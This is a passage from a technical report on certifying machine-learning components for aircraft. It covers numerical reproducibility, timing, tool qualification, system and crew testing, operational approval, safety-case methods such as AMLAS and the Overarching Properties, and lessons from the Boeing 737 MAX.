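For the newer version of the weight estimator, the team required the deployed model's output to match the trained model's bit for bit. They tested nine combinations of processor, compiler, compiler settings and number format, and eight passed on the test data. The ninth used an instruction that multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once, whereas the trained model rounded twice. Rounding once is usually more accurate, but it made the outputs differ. Disabling the instruction in the compiler solved the problem.

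Matching the model exactly lets the applicant reuse the accuracy results from the training computer. An exact match is practical for a small network on a simple processor. For a large network trained on graphics processors, engineers would have to reproduce the order of millions of additions inside software that changes with every release, so an error budget is more realistic.

### Execution time and memory

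An answer must be on time as well as correct to be useful. ACAS X updates its instructions about once a second, and the weight estimator had a limit of 1 millisecond per estimate. A typical network suits such deadlines because it performs the same number of multiplications for every input, in loops of fixed length.

The time can still vary, because the processor may have to wait for data from memory or share that memory with other programs. Boniol and colleagues ran their decision diagram with ten million random inputs on a small embedded computer. The average time was 7.4 microseconds, but the longest was 5,786. When they put the same diagram on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task, every answer took between 1.2 and 2.2 microseconds.

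Certification depends on the worst-case execution time, which measurements may not capture. Valot and colleagues measured the estimator's speed on two aviation-grade processors and concluded that speed was not a problem for this small model. They did not calculate this worst case, which would need extra margins for memory delays and interference between processor cores.

Storing weights as 16-bit integers can also make the model faster, because it halves the memory they need. This helps most when the model is too large for the processor's fast local memory. For a model that already fits in that memory, the team found 32-bit floating point the better compromise, because engineers must choose and justify a scale for every set of integers.

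### Accelerators

Networks that interpret images may need billions of multiplications per second, more than an ordinary flight computer can manage. Accelerators are chips or circuits that do many of these multiplications at once. The Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA) is an accelerator design for FPGAs. Because it is open source, engineers can examine how it works, which is often impossible with commercial graphics processors. Daedalean has used a similar design for its image networks.

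The VTA multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in a 32-bit format. The wider format is necessary because the sum of sixteen products can reach about 260,000, far beyond the range of a 16-bit integer. Integer addition needs no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as the sum fits. Exact copies are therefore much easier to make with integers than with floating-point numbers.

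A compiler turns a neural network into instructions for the Versatile Tensor Accelerator. The original compiler made so many transformations that engineers could hardly trace a result back to the network. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) wrote a simpler one from scratch, described in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*. Their compiler turns each layer into a multiplication of two matrices, pads them with zeros, cuts them into 16-by-16 blocks and writes the instructions for multiplying the blocks. Engineers can inspect the output of every step.

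They tested the compiler on LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and two simulators of the accelerator produced exactly the expected output. The calculation took 6,358 clock cycles, or 9.8 microseconds at 650 MHz, not counting the time to move data in and out of the accelerator, which can be considerable. The team also had to link the layers by hand, and an ordinary processor rearranged the data between some of them. The test is good evidence that the compiler works correctly on a small network, but it does not show how fast a runway detector would run on a real aircraft.

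### Qualifying the tools

Every program between the training data and the aircraft could introduce an error. An applicant can either check a tool's output each time or qualify the tool, which means providing evidence that it is reliable enough to make the check unnecessary. DO-330, the aviation standard for tool qualification, has stricter requirements for a tool that could put an error into the aircraft's software than for a tool that could only fail to find one.

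For the weight estimator, the team drew the network's calculations in SCADE, a design program with a qualified code generator, which let the team skip the usual low-level tests of the generated code. The team kept the network's weights in a separate file and had the flight computer verify them with a checksum at startup. The team had to do more work by hand in SCADE because the open-source generators it had considered could not handle this type of network.

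ACETONE, one of those open-source generators, turns a description of a neural network into C code for safety-critical systems. Valot and colleagues used it in 2025 for a simpler network that estimates the loads on an aircraft. On an embedded processor, the generated code's output differed from the trained model's by at most 0.0000007. That is a good result for one network, but an applicant who wanted to rely on ACETONE without checking the code it generates would have to qualify the tool.

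Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, list what a development platform should offer to make this easier. Repeating an operation must always give the same result, and engineers must be able to trace each part of the generated code to a layer of the original network. The platform must also record every step and setting, and define precisely what each operation means. AIDGE, the French platform they were helping to develop, is meant to meet these conditions and generate some of the certification evidence automatically.

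The programs that prove properties of networks raise the same question. An applicant who uses a proof in place of tests depends on the program that produced it, and some of these programs, such as α,β-CROWN, themselves calculate with rounded numbers. Qualifying a research tool that changes every year would be difficult. It is more practical for the tool to record its proof in enough detail for a much simpler program to check, because the applicant would then need to qualify only the checker.

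## Testing the complete system with its crew and approving its use

Once the model runs correctly on the flight computer, the applicant has to show that it works with a real camera, the rest of the aircraft and a crew. Some dangerous problems appear only at this stage, because they come from interactions between parts that each meet their own requirements.

### Faults that appear only in the complete system

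Suppose a mechanic replaces the camera of a landing system and leaves it misaligned by 1°. The network still finds the runway in every image, but from 3 kilometres away the system calculates a position about 52 metres too far to one side, which is more than the width of a 45-metre runway.

Delays also add up. If the camera, network, tracking software and display of a traffic-warning system together take 0.8 seconds, two aircraft closing at 250 knots come about 100 metres nearer before the warning appears. That may be harmless, but if the pilot's own aircraft is turning at 3° per second, the marker appears 2.4° away from the traffic and the pilot looks in the wrong place.

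Other equipment can also interfere. An aircraft with a radio transmitter may appear twice on the display, once from the camera and once from the receiver, leading the crew to search for a second aircraft that does not exist. Software that merges these duplicates may also merge two real aircraft into one.

In a closed loop, the system's output changes its next input. A taxiing system steers, the aircraft moves, and the next image depends on where it went. Recorded images cannot reproduce this, because the aircraft in the recording does not respond. Suppose the network measures the distance from the centreline perfectly, and at each step the steering removes 80% of the measured distance:

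new offset = current offset − 0.8 × measured offset

If the measurement is up to date, an aircraft that starts 1 metre to the right is 0.2 metres away after one step and 0.04 metres after two. If the measurement is two steps old, the aircraft swings 1.56 metres to the left, then 2.15 metres to the right, and keeps swinging wider, even though the network makes no error in any image. To stop this, engineers would have to shorten the delay or have the controller correct less than about 62% of the offset at each step.

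### From simulation to flight

Engineers look for such problems in four stages, replacing simulated parts with real ones as they go.

| Stage | Real parts | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The software | Results of thousands of encounters, including ones too dangerous to fly | Effects that the simulator leaves out or simplifies |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The flight computer and often the display, connected to a simulated aircraft | Delays, overloads and the response to deliberate faults | Effects of real light, weather and vibration |
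| Ground test | The complete installation in a parked or taxiing aircraft | Wiring faults, radio interference, power interruptions and camera misalignment | Behaviour at flying speeds, heights and attitudes |
| Flight test | Everything | Whether the installed system performs as the earlier stages predicted | Rare failures and situations too dangerous to stage |

In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues describe how to choose scenarios for automated air traffic systems. The team first lists ordinary variations, such as normal sensor errors, transmission delays and typical human reaction times, and then rarer events, such as equipment failures and extreme weather. It then builds scenarios in which these could combine to cause harm. Ordinary variations are easy to neglect, but a slightly delayed image, some haze and a slow pilot reaction may together be as dangerous as an equipment failure.

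Hardware-in-the-loop tests are the best place to insert faults. For example, testers can freeze the camera's image on an empty sky. The network then keeps reporting no traffic, so another part of the system has to check that the images are changing.

Flight tests are the most realistic tests, but they produce little data. A hundred staged encounters without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 3%. The test pilots also keep a safe height difference, which changes the camera's view. An aircraft 500 feet below is about 3° below the horizon at 3 kilometres and more than 8° below it at 1 kilometre, so the camera may view it against the ground. An aircraft at the same height on a true collision course would stay near the horizon. The applicant therefore uses flight tests mainly to check the simulator, and relies on the simulator for encounters that are too dangerous to fly.

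### Validating the simulator

A simulator is valid for a particular use if its results are close enough to reality for that use. Authorities approve simulators for pilot training by comparing their handling and performance with flight-test data, within set tolerances. That approval does not show that a neural network would respond to the simulated images as it does to real ones. Likewise, a program that generates excellent camera images on an office computer is not suitable for measuring a crew's workload.

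To validate a simulator for a traffic detector, engineers can fly a set of encounters and record the images, the lighting and both aircraft's positions. They then recreate each encounter in the simulator and compare the detector's results with those from the flight. Suppose the detector first finds the other aircraft at an average distance of 3.0 kilometres in flight and 3.6 kilometres in simulation. At a closing speed of 250 knots, the simulator overstates the warning time by almost five seconds.

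A simulator should reproduce the causes of the detector's misses as well as the miss rate. If the detector misses five encounters out of a hundred in flight and a different five in simulation, the simulator has the right miss rate but does not reproduce what caused the misses in flight. Engineers who adjust the simulator to fit the flights need further flights to check it, just as a model must be tested on data that was not used to develop it.

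### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Applicants often rely on the crew to catch the remaining errors. In September 2026, EASA told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that having a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a clear and workable role, with suitable training, alerts and means of override. It suggested that authorities ask whether the role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

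To correct an error, a pilot has to notice it, understand it, choose a response and carry it out in time. If the pilot has a 90% chance of completing each step once the earlier ones are done, the chance of completing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

Noticing the error may be the hardest step when the system is nearly always right. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* reports that controllers respond more slowly when automation handles routine tasks. The review also reports that work that demands constant attention but little physical activity reliably makes people worse at detecting events.

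People who trust a system too much also tend to discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recounts studies of conventional automation in aviation and monitoring tasks, in which users overlooked problems the system did not flag and followed its wrong advice. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. A pilot who must open another page to check a recommendation is similarly tempted to skip the check, although the experiment did not involve flying.

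Too little trust is also dangerous. Crews who get many false warnings may ignore a real one, and EASA notes that poor reliability or a poor interface can lead users to switch a system off.

### How crews respond to collision warnings

Pilots' responses to TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, show how far real crews can depart from what designers expect. The system contains no machine learning, its instructions are short, and crews train to follow them. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data from nine million flight hours to check what pilots did after an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". They classified 38% of instructions as followed and 58% as either not followed or flown in the opposite direction. The results were much better 12 seconds after the instruction, but crews still flew almost a third of instructions incorrectly.

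FlightGlobal reported on a study in which pilots' compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, however long the instruction lasted. About half of the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, and the rate of opposite reactions reached 22%. The study did not investigate the reasons, so it does not show that the pilots distrusted the system. Some may have seen the other aircraft, and others may have misread the display. An applicant whose safety assessment assumes that crews will promptly obey a new warning needs to measure whether they do.

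*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic controllers, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The controllers' present tools are not fully dependable, but their work is safe because they have learned, partly from colleagues, when to rely on each tool. The study concludes that AI tools need not be perfect either, as long as controllers can recognise the limits of their trust. This is a sensible aim, but it requires the tools' errors to follow a pattern people can learn. For example, a pilot can learn that a detector is poor in haze, but there is no such pattern to learn when a network misses an aircraft in one image and finds it in a nearly identical one.

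### Experiments with pilots and controllers

For large aeroplanes, CS 25.1302 requires a flight deck that helps crews avoid errors and manage the ones they make. According to the accompanying guidance, nobody can predict the probability of a crew error, so an applicant cannot simply enter one in a fault tree. Most of the evidence has to come from trials with representative users.

Trials can begin before the system exists. In a "Wizard of Oz" trial, for example, a hidden person produces the outputs the finished system would give. Lanzi and colleagues recommend usability tests at earlier stages of development, and simulations with people, including Wizard of Oz trials, from the middle stages on.

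Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested 32 professional pilots on diversions, in which a flight cannot reach its planned destination and the crew must choose another airport. The pilots made a series of decisions with four versions of a support system:

- The first recommended up to three airports once an emergency began.
- The second gave no recommendations, but pointed out possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, such as a wet runway.
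- The third gave these hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.
- The fourth showed the same basic information without AI.

With continuous hints, pilots thought more about matters the system did not cover. They decided faster when the system combined hints with recommendations. Zhang and colleagues explain that a recommendation encourages people to reason backwards from the answer, while continuous information lets them reason forwards from the situation. They also found that interrupting this forward reasoning could undo the benefit. Two interfaces to the same model can therefore produce different decisions, so an applicant who changes the display may need to run new trials even if the model stays the same.

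Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, studied 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. A program proposed course changes to keep aircraft apart. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines possible solutions, rather than a trained model. One display showed only the proposed solution, and another added a coloured map of the safe and unsafe alternatives the program had considered. With the map, measurements of brain activity showed a lower workload, and both groups were more willing to use the program.

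An authority cannot tell from those benefits whether controllers would reject a bad proposal. Greater willingness to use a tool may even be harmful when the tool is wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations led people, including experts, to rely on AI too much. An applicant should therefore include wrong advice in the trials and count how often users accept it.

*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* used a suitable design, in which controllers worked for eight minutes with a high level of automation, eight with their usual tools and eight with automation that malfunctioned. Traffic was heavy, with more than 15 aircraft at a time and up to three conflicts at once. Eight minutes may still be too short for controllers to trust the automation as much as they would after months of reliable service.

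Finding enough participants is another problem. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* used 204 university students, half with each degree of automation. Unmanned Airspace reported a trial of AI advice with eight licensed controllers, each with more than ten years' experience. The larger group can reveal smaller differences, but students do not have a professional's habits. An applicant can use students to compare early designs and reserve the scarce professionals for the final design.

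### Explanations, alerts and time to take over

The explanations engineers use to examine a network rarely suit a crew. EASA asks for explanations that the user can understand and use to judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. The right amount of detail depends on the task, the user's experience and the time available.

The timing of an explanation matters as much as its content. If a system can lower the landing gear by itself, it should inform the crew first, because the extra drag will affect how the aircraft flies. In an emergency that leaves only seconds to act, an explanation may distract the crew, who can ask for it afterwards. EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as a kind of explanation, since they can use it to work out why the system acted as it did.

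When the system fails, the crew needs to know what has stopped working, how this affects the output and what to use instead. A new alert must also fit the flight deck's existing colours and sounds. A pilot busy with the radio may notice a light sooner than a spoken message. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is particularly concerned about systems that reach the limits of their ODD and stop giving answers, or give invented ones, without alerting the user (quoted by Halldale). The monitors described earlier can detect some of these cases, but only a trial with crews can show whether pilots notice the message and respond correctly.

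The Association also wants people to remain the only decision-makers. But legal authority is of little use if the pilot has no time to exercise it. Suppose a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway turns 5° off course at 10 metres per second, with 4 metres between the outer wheel and the edge. The aircraft drifts sideways at about 0.87 metres per second, so the wheel reaches the edge in 4.6 seconds. If the pilot takes two seconds to notice, two to take control and one to turn the aircraft, the wheel reaches the edge first, even if the override works perfectly. At 7 metres per second, the pilot has 6.6 seconds. The applicant could therefore limit the taxiing speed, provided that trials confirm that pilots who are not expecting the error respond within five seconds.

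### Approval for operation

A speed limit of this kind protects the aircraft only if crews know about and follow it. The authority that oversees an airline decides whether that airline can meet such conditions, and this decision is separate from approval of the design. EASA keeps this division in its plans for AI, which list the rules on aircrew and on air traffic controllers' licences as separate regulations to amend.

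The two decisions share some documents. The manufacturer writes the flight manual, the maintenance instructions and a master list of equipment that may be out of service during a flight. The airline then prepares its own procedures, training and minimum equipment list. Its list must be at least as strict as the manufacturer's. The entries below are invented examples for a traffic detector.

| Item | What it settles | Possible entry |
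|---|---|---|
| Flight manual limitations | The conditions that crews must respect | Use in daylight only |
| Procedures | Who does what, and when | One pilot searches the areas outside the camera's view |
| Crew training | What crews must know and practise | Respond to traffic that the detector does not find |
| Minimum equipment list | How long the aircraft may fly with the system broken | Three days, with the display switched off |
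| Maintenance instructions | How mechanics keep the system in its approved condition | Check the alignment after replacing the camera |

The crew must be able to tell whether a limitation is met. They can judge "daylight only" themselves, but a pilot cannot tell whether an image has the minimum contrast stated in the ODD. For conditions like this, the system must measure the image and inform the crew, and EASA expects training and procedures to cover how the crew responds to these messages.

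Training simulators can lead crews to trust a traffic detector more than they should. A simulator stores the position of every aircraft it generates, so the easiest way to imitate the detector is to display them all. Crews would then practise with a detector that never misses. The training version has to reproduce the real detector's misses and false alarms.

Airlines do not always follow approved conditions. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found aircraft flying daily in Europe with TCAS out of service, or in a mode that alerts pilots to traffic but gives no instructions to avoid it. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that an average of 50 aircraft a day used the limited mode for longer than their minimum equipment lists allowed. An applicant who counts on quick repairs should check how long airlines take to repair similar equipment.

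### A traffic detector that leads crews to stop looking outside

In a hypothetical case, a small aeroplane has a forward-facing camera system that marks other aircraft on a display. The system covers the area from which 60% of conflicts come and misses one in 1,000 of the conflicts there. Without it, pilots fail to see 30% of conflicting aircraft in time. The applicant assumes that pilots will notice every aircraft the system marks and will keep looking outside as before.

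| Situation | Missed in front, out of 600 | Missed elsewhere, out of 400 | Total missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Detector, with pilots looking outside as before | 0.2 | 120 | About 120 |
| Detector, with pilots missing 90% of unmarked aircraft | 0.5 | 360 | About 361 |

If the assumption is right, the system prevents 60% of the misses. But after months of the display showing traffic before they see it, pilots watch the display and miss 90% of the aircraft it does not mark. The aeroplane is then less safe than it was without the detector, even though the detector still meets its requirement. The detector makes the aeroplane less safe once pilots miss more than about 75% of unmarked aircraft. A perfect network would not help, because nearly all the missed aircraft are outside the camera's view.

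Neither tests of the model nor hardware-in-the-loop tests would reveal the problem, since the equipment works. Flight tests would probably miss it too, because test pilots know the system's limits, expect traffic, and don't fly with the system long enough to lose the habit of searching. The hazard assessment should at least record the assumption about looking outside, as the assessment of Daedalean's system did, so that someone has a reason to test it. But EASA gives a visual traffic detector as an example of an AI system that is not expected to change how the crew works and therefore needs no special human-factors guidance. An applicant who took this as a finding about the product might never run the necessary trial.

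A simulator trial with ordinary pilots would catch the problem. Half of the crews fly with the display and half without it, over several sessions so that the first group has time to get used to it. In the last session, an aircraft approaches from the side without warning. With 20 crews in each group, the applicant would expect about 14 of the crews without the display to see the aircraft in time, but only two of the crews with the display. Each crew can be tested this way only once, because it will search more carefully after the first surprise.

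Eye tracking can reveal the change earlier. *Vision-Based Flying Obstacle Detection for Avoiding Midair Collisions* describes a common rule that pilots should spend at least 80% of their time looking outside. The trial can measure how far each group falls short of this and which parts of the sky it neglects. It should compare the groups in the same phase of flight, because looking outside less is sometimes correct. In *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences*, Fu, Peña and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 36 licensed pilots during simulated instrument approaches in poor visibility and found that pilots spent little time looking outside during successful approaches.

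The simulator must also be valid for this purpose. From 3 kilometres away, a fuselage 1.2 metres wide covers about 1.4 arcminutes of a pilot's view. If each pixel of the simulator's screen covers 2 arcminutes, the fuselage is smaller than a pixel, and pilots may miss it because of the screen rather than the detector. The applicant should first compare the distances at which pilots notice aircraft in the simulator and in flight.

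If the trial confirms the problem, the applicant can add side cameras, shade the uncovered areas on the display or train crews to search them. A warning in the flight manual to keep looking outside is cheaper, but crews may ignore it. After any of these changes, the applicant has to repeat the trial with new crews, because the first group will be expecting an aircraft from the side.

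## Presenting the evidence and judging whether it is enough

After the crew trials, the applicant has a hazard assessment, records of the data and training, test results, perhaps some proofs, and reports from simulators and flights. People at the authority who took no part in this work must decide whether the evidence justifies approval. The applicant can either show that it has met every objective on a prescribed list or write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use.

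### A list of objectives or an argument

DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D. A reviewer looks for evidence that the applicant has met each one. Graydon, Habli and colleagues explain in *Arguing Conformance* that outsiders usually gain confidence in software this way, from its conformance to a standard. Sometimes they need to know more than whether it conforms. For example, an aircraft maker that reuses an operating system designed for cars has to find out whether the properties that made the system safe in a car also make it safe in an aircraft.

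When the objectives are already listed, the applicant and the authority negotiate only how the applicant will meet them. If the technology is too new for experts to agree on objectives, the applicant must also propose them and argue that they are sufficient, according to Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding*. EASA's concept paper and the draft ED-324 are attempts to list objectives for machine learning.

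### AMLAS

The best-known method for building a safety case for a learned component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the team produces evidence and fits it into a ready-made argument pattern. The process yields 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians.

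The requirements stage turns a safety need into something a team can measure. For instance, a car may need to identify pedestrians near a crossing and locate them correctly. The requirement for the network might then be that the box it draws around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

At the verification stage, the team supports each requirement with tests, mathematical proof or both, and justifies its choice. A log has to show that the people who verified the model worked independently of those who developed it. Hawkins and colleagues also require the team to explain why any property it proves captures the requirement.

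AMLAS covers only the ML component, and mainly supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. It assumes that the safety requirements allocated to the component are correct, and leaves the evidence for this to the safety case for the whole system. It also does not develop the argument that the test equipment adequately represents the computer on which the model will run, so an applicant has to write that argument without a pattern to follow.

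### Overarching Properties

The Overarching Properties are a more general basis for an argument. They began at an FAA workshop in December 2015, and an international working group settled their wording in 2019. The table shows how they apply to the landing-gear warning described earlier and to a runway detector.

| Property | What the applicant must show | Gear warning | Runway detector |
|---|---|---|---|
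| Intent | The written description of the intended behaviour correctly and completely records what is needed, including the demands of the safety assessment and regulations | The requirement says that the aircraft must be descending | The operating conditions and permitted error rate suit the actual operation |
| Correctness | The product behaves as described in all foreseeable conditions, normal and abnormal | The warning passes its tests at 499, 500 and 501 feet | The installed detector keeps within its error rate |
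| Innocuity | Nothing in the product beyond what the description requires has an effect that compromises the safety assessment | No leftover branch can mute the warning | Nothing else the network has learned is dangerous |

Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, acknowledges that nobody has conclusively demonstrated that these three properties are enough to justify approval. To judge whether a particular product has them, the working group tried to write criteria that reviewers could apply, but trials in 2018 exposed deficiencies in these criteria. The group then decided to require an explicit argument for each product.

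Delseny and colleagues consider the properties too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance without refinement. Daw and Holloway reply that the properties are deliberately abstract so that they can suit many technologies, and list fourteen trials. *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, by Daw, Beecher and colleagues, describes one in which a physical model replaced ordinary written requirements for a drone. Another trial involved a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. The team established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because of doubts about how well its data represented real use. Even if such a monitor were harmless, an authority could not approve it on that basis alone, because equipment must also perform its intended function.

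*Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* applies the properties to three more aviation systems. According to the paper, explicit arguments should help authorities compare the methods that different applicants propose for similar technology. The FAA's research has also moved on to harder cases, and in July 2026 the agency published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), which builds such an argument for a function at the strictest level.

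### An argument for one claim

Suppose an applicant has a DAL C runway detector like that of Durand and colleagues, with the same limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches, and has recorded 30,000 approaches without a failure. The applicant claims that the installed detector will meet this limit in daylight operation. This claim depends on at least four others, each open to doubts that could defeat it. Specialists call these doubts defeaters.

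| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | How to resolve the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 10,000 approaches is acceptable | Hazard assessment and fault tree | Crews notice a missing runway outline later than the fault tree assumes | Measure their response in a simulator |
| The recorded approaches resemble normal operation | Comparison with a year of airline flights | Every runway in the recordings has dark tyre marks | Test on newly resurfaced runways |
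| The detector failed on none of them | Test log and labelled images | The team labelled the images by correcting the detector's own output | Have other people label a sample from scratch |
| The installed detector behaves like the tested one | Matching outputs on the flight computer | The production camera has a different lens | Repeat some approaches with the production camera |

The numbers also depend on these answers. The 30,000 approaches are just enough to show that the detector meets the limit, but only if they are independent. Suppose the aircraft flew them in groups of five, each group to the same runway in the same light, and each group gives no more information than one approach. The applicant then has only 6,000 independent results, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises to 5 × 10⁻⁴.

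Even a small remaining doubt can outweigh the measured failure rate. Suppose the assessor sees a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the detector would fail in one approach out of 100. Taking both possibilities into account, the expected failure rate is:

0.95 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.05 × 10⁻² ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁴

This is six times the limit. Another 30,000 approaches of the same kind would hardly change the result, because the mistake might affect them too. The applicant should spend the money on testing resurfaced runways or relabelling images instead.

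### What the trial applications found

Several research teams have tried these approaches on real or imagined systems, but none of the trials led to a certificate. The table summarises the outcomes, and the details show how much each depends on the team's assumptions.

| Trial | Met | Replaced or set aside | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of DAL D systems | All applicable objectives, on paper | Model takes the place of low-level requirements | Everything that requires a real system |
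| Runway sign reader, DAL D | 8 of 11 objectives | Training data count as part of the requirements | Software architecture, loading the software, fit with the flight computer |
| Runway sign reader, DAL C | 14 of 23 additional objectives | 4 through tests of the model alone, 4 through the architecture | Data and control coupling |
| ADIMA, DAL D and DAL A | EASA objectives in the team's compliance table | Ethics, explanation and human factors set aside as not applicable | 13 EASA objectives and several defeaters |
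| Air Sight, DAL D | No result for each objective | A score of 74.7 out of 100 | Monitoring, usability, audits and change control |

The DAL D analysis, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, also depends on how it classifies the model. It counts the trained network as low-level requirements, and DO-178C has no objectives for those at level D, so the difficulty of tracing individual weights to a purpose does not count against the applicant. This is a legitimate reading of the standard, but it doesn't make the network easier to understand. The analysis also avoids treating the weights as a configuration file, because the applicant would then have to verify all the behaviour the file could produce.

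Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, then built the DAL D version of the sign reader described earlier, using 500 images from a flight simulator and about 50 real frames from online videos. The network had to find at least 95% of the signs and found more than 99%. But the team examined failures on the test images and retrained the network until it passed, so the result probably overstates how well the network would do on new images. The team also met two objectives automatically, because one document served as both the system requirements and the software requirements.

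For DAL C, *Runway Sign Classifier* adds a second network with a different design. Another person developed it in another programming language and trained it on images from another simulator. A monitor blocks the output unless both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. The paper argues that each network then needs only DAL D assurance, and that the architecture makes up for missing traceability and coverage. It says the architecture justifies five objectives, but its table supports this for only four. The fifth concerns how parts of the software exchange data and control one another. According to the table, ordinary methods would work for this objective, but the study left it out.

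The argument depends on how often both networks make the same mistake, which the paper does not report. The team measured how closely the two boxes overlap and set the threshold so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. The threshold is 0.32, where 1 means identical boxes, so two boxes of equal size can pass even if one is shifted sideways by half its width. The argument might also break EASA's rule against lowering assurance levels inside an ML constituent.

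ADIMA identifies the device connected to an aircraft computer from the device's electrical behaviour. Luettig and colleagues tested it with coloured LEDs for cabin lighting (DAL D) and emergency lighting (DAL A). They did not cover thirteen of EASA's objectives. Seven of these do not apply at DAL D, and most of the others concern plans and procedures outside the project's scope. Luettig and colleagues found that the objectives change little between DAL D and DAL A, so a minor function needs almost as much work as a critical one.

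One of ADIMA's two networks names the LED's colour. It was right about every LED of the kinds it was trained on, but it also gave a colour to every motor and empty socket, usually with near-total confidence. The other network checks for unfamiliar devices and caught these errors. But when the team tested a different model of green LED, which behaves electrically like a blue one, neither network detected the difference. The argument based on the Overarching Properties had exposed this kind of weakness, since the team could not show that it had thought of every device someone might connect.

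Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, combine automatic checks and human reviews into an "assurance profile". Their example, Air Sight, identifies military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. The overall score is a weighted average:

0.30 × 78.2 + 0.35 × 90.0 + 0.20 × 52.5 + 0.15 × 61.5 ≈ 74.7

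The four terms are development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management. The method rates 74.7 as "moderate assurance", although quality assurance alone would rate as "insufficient". A system with perfect verification and only 35 for quality assurance would also get 74.7. Under DO-178C, a good test result cannot compensate for an objective the applicant has not met. The profile helps a team find its weakest areas, but an authority should not base approval on the total.

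### How an authority examines a project

An authority cannot read everything an applicant produces. Software audits usually take place in the four stages mentioned for PilotEye, so that auditors can find serious problems in the plans before the company builds a product around them. For a learned component, auditors could first check that the team set its acceptance limits before training. In the second audit, they could trace a few images from the ODD through labelling into the dataset. In the third, they could examine failed tests, including those of models the team discarded, and in the fourth, the unresolved problems and the identity of the final weights.

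Auditors work from samples. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the chance is only 26%, and the auditor needs about 300 labels to reach 95%. Auditors therefore also choose items where they expect errors, such as the few images taken at dusk.

The authority's staff or its delegates witness important tests in person. They first confirm that the equipment matches its approved description. For a neural network, this check covers the weights, the camera and the code that prepares each image. The authority could also keep the hidden test images itself, a task that Durand and colleagues give to a separate team.

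Independence means that the person who checks a piece of work did not produce it. DO-178C requires this for 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, but for only 5 of 62 at level C and 2 of 26 at level D. In the ADIMA project, the person who collected the test data also implemented the system, and Luettig and colleagues acknowledge that they could not provide the independence required at higher levels. Even separate teams can miss the same errors if they use the same images or labelling company.

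Authorities also delegate much of the checking to manufacturers. The FAA authorises certain company employees to make findings on its behalf, while EASA approves a company's design organisation, which must verify its own work independently. EASA decides how closely to examine a project based on its novelty, complexity and criticality, and on the company's record. Delegation is practical because the manufacturer has far more engineers who know the product. When a product uses machine learning, the authority may also have few specialists able to challenge the manufacturer's engineers.

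### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Neither aircraft used machine learning. In both accidents, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor activated MCAS, a function that moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. MCAS operated as its designers had specified, repeatedly pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to recover.

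Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, which allowed the design to depend on one sensor. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault behind it, so the test pilots did not face the other warnings that the same fault set off in the accidents.

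Boeing also changed MCAS during development, extending it to low speeds and increasing how far it could move the stabiliser at one time from 0.6° to 2.5°. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other authorities, concluded that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently.

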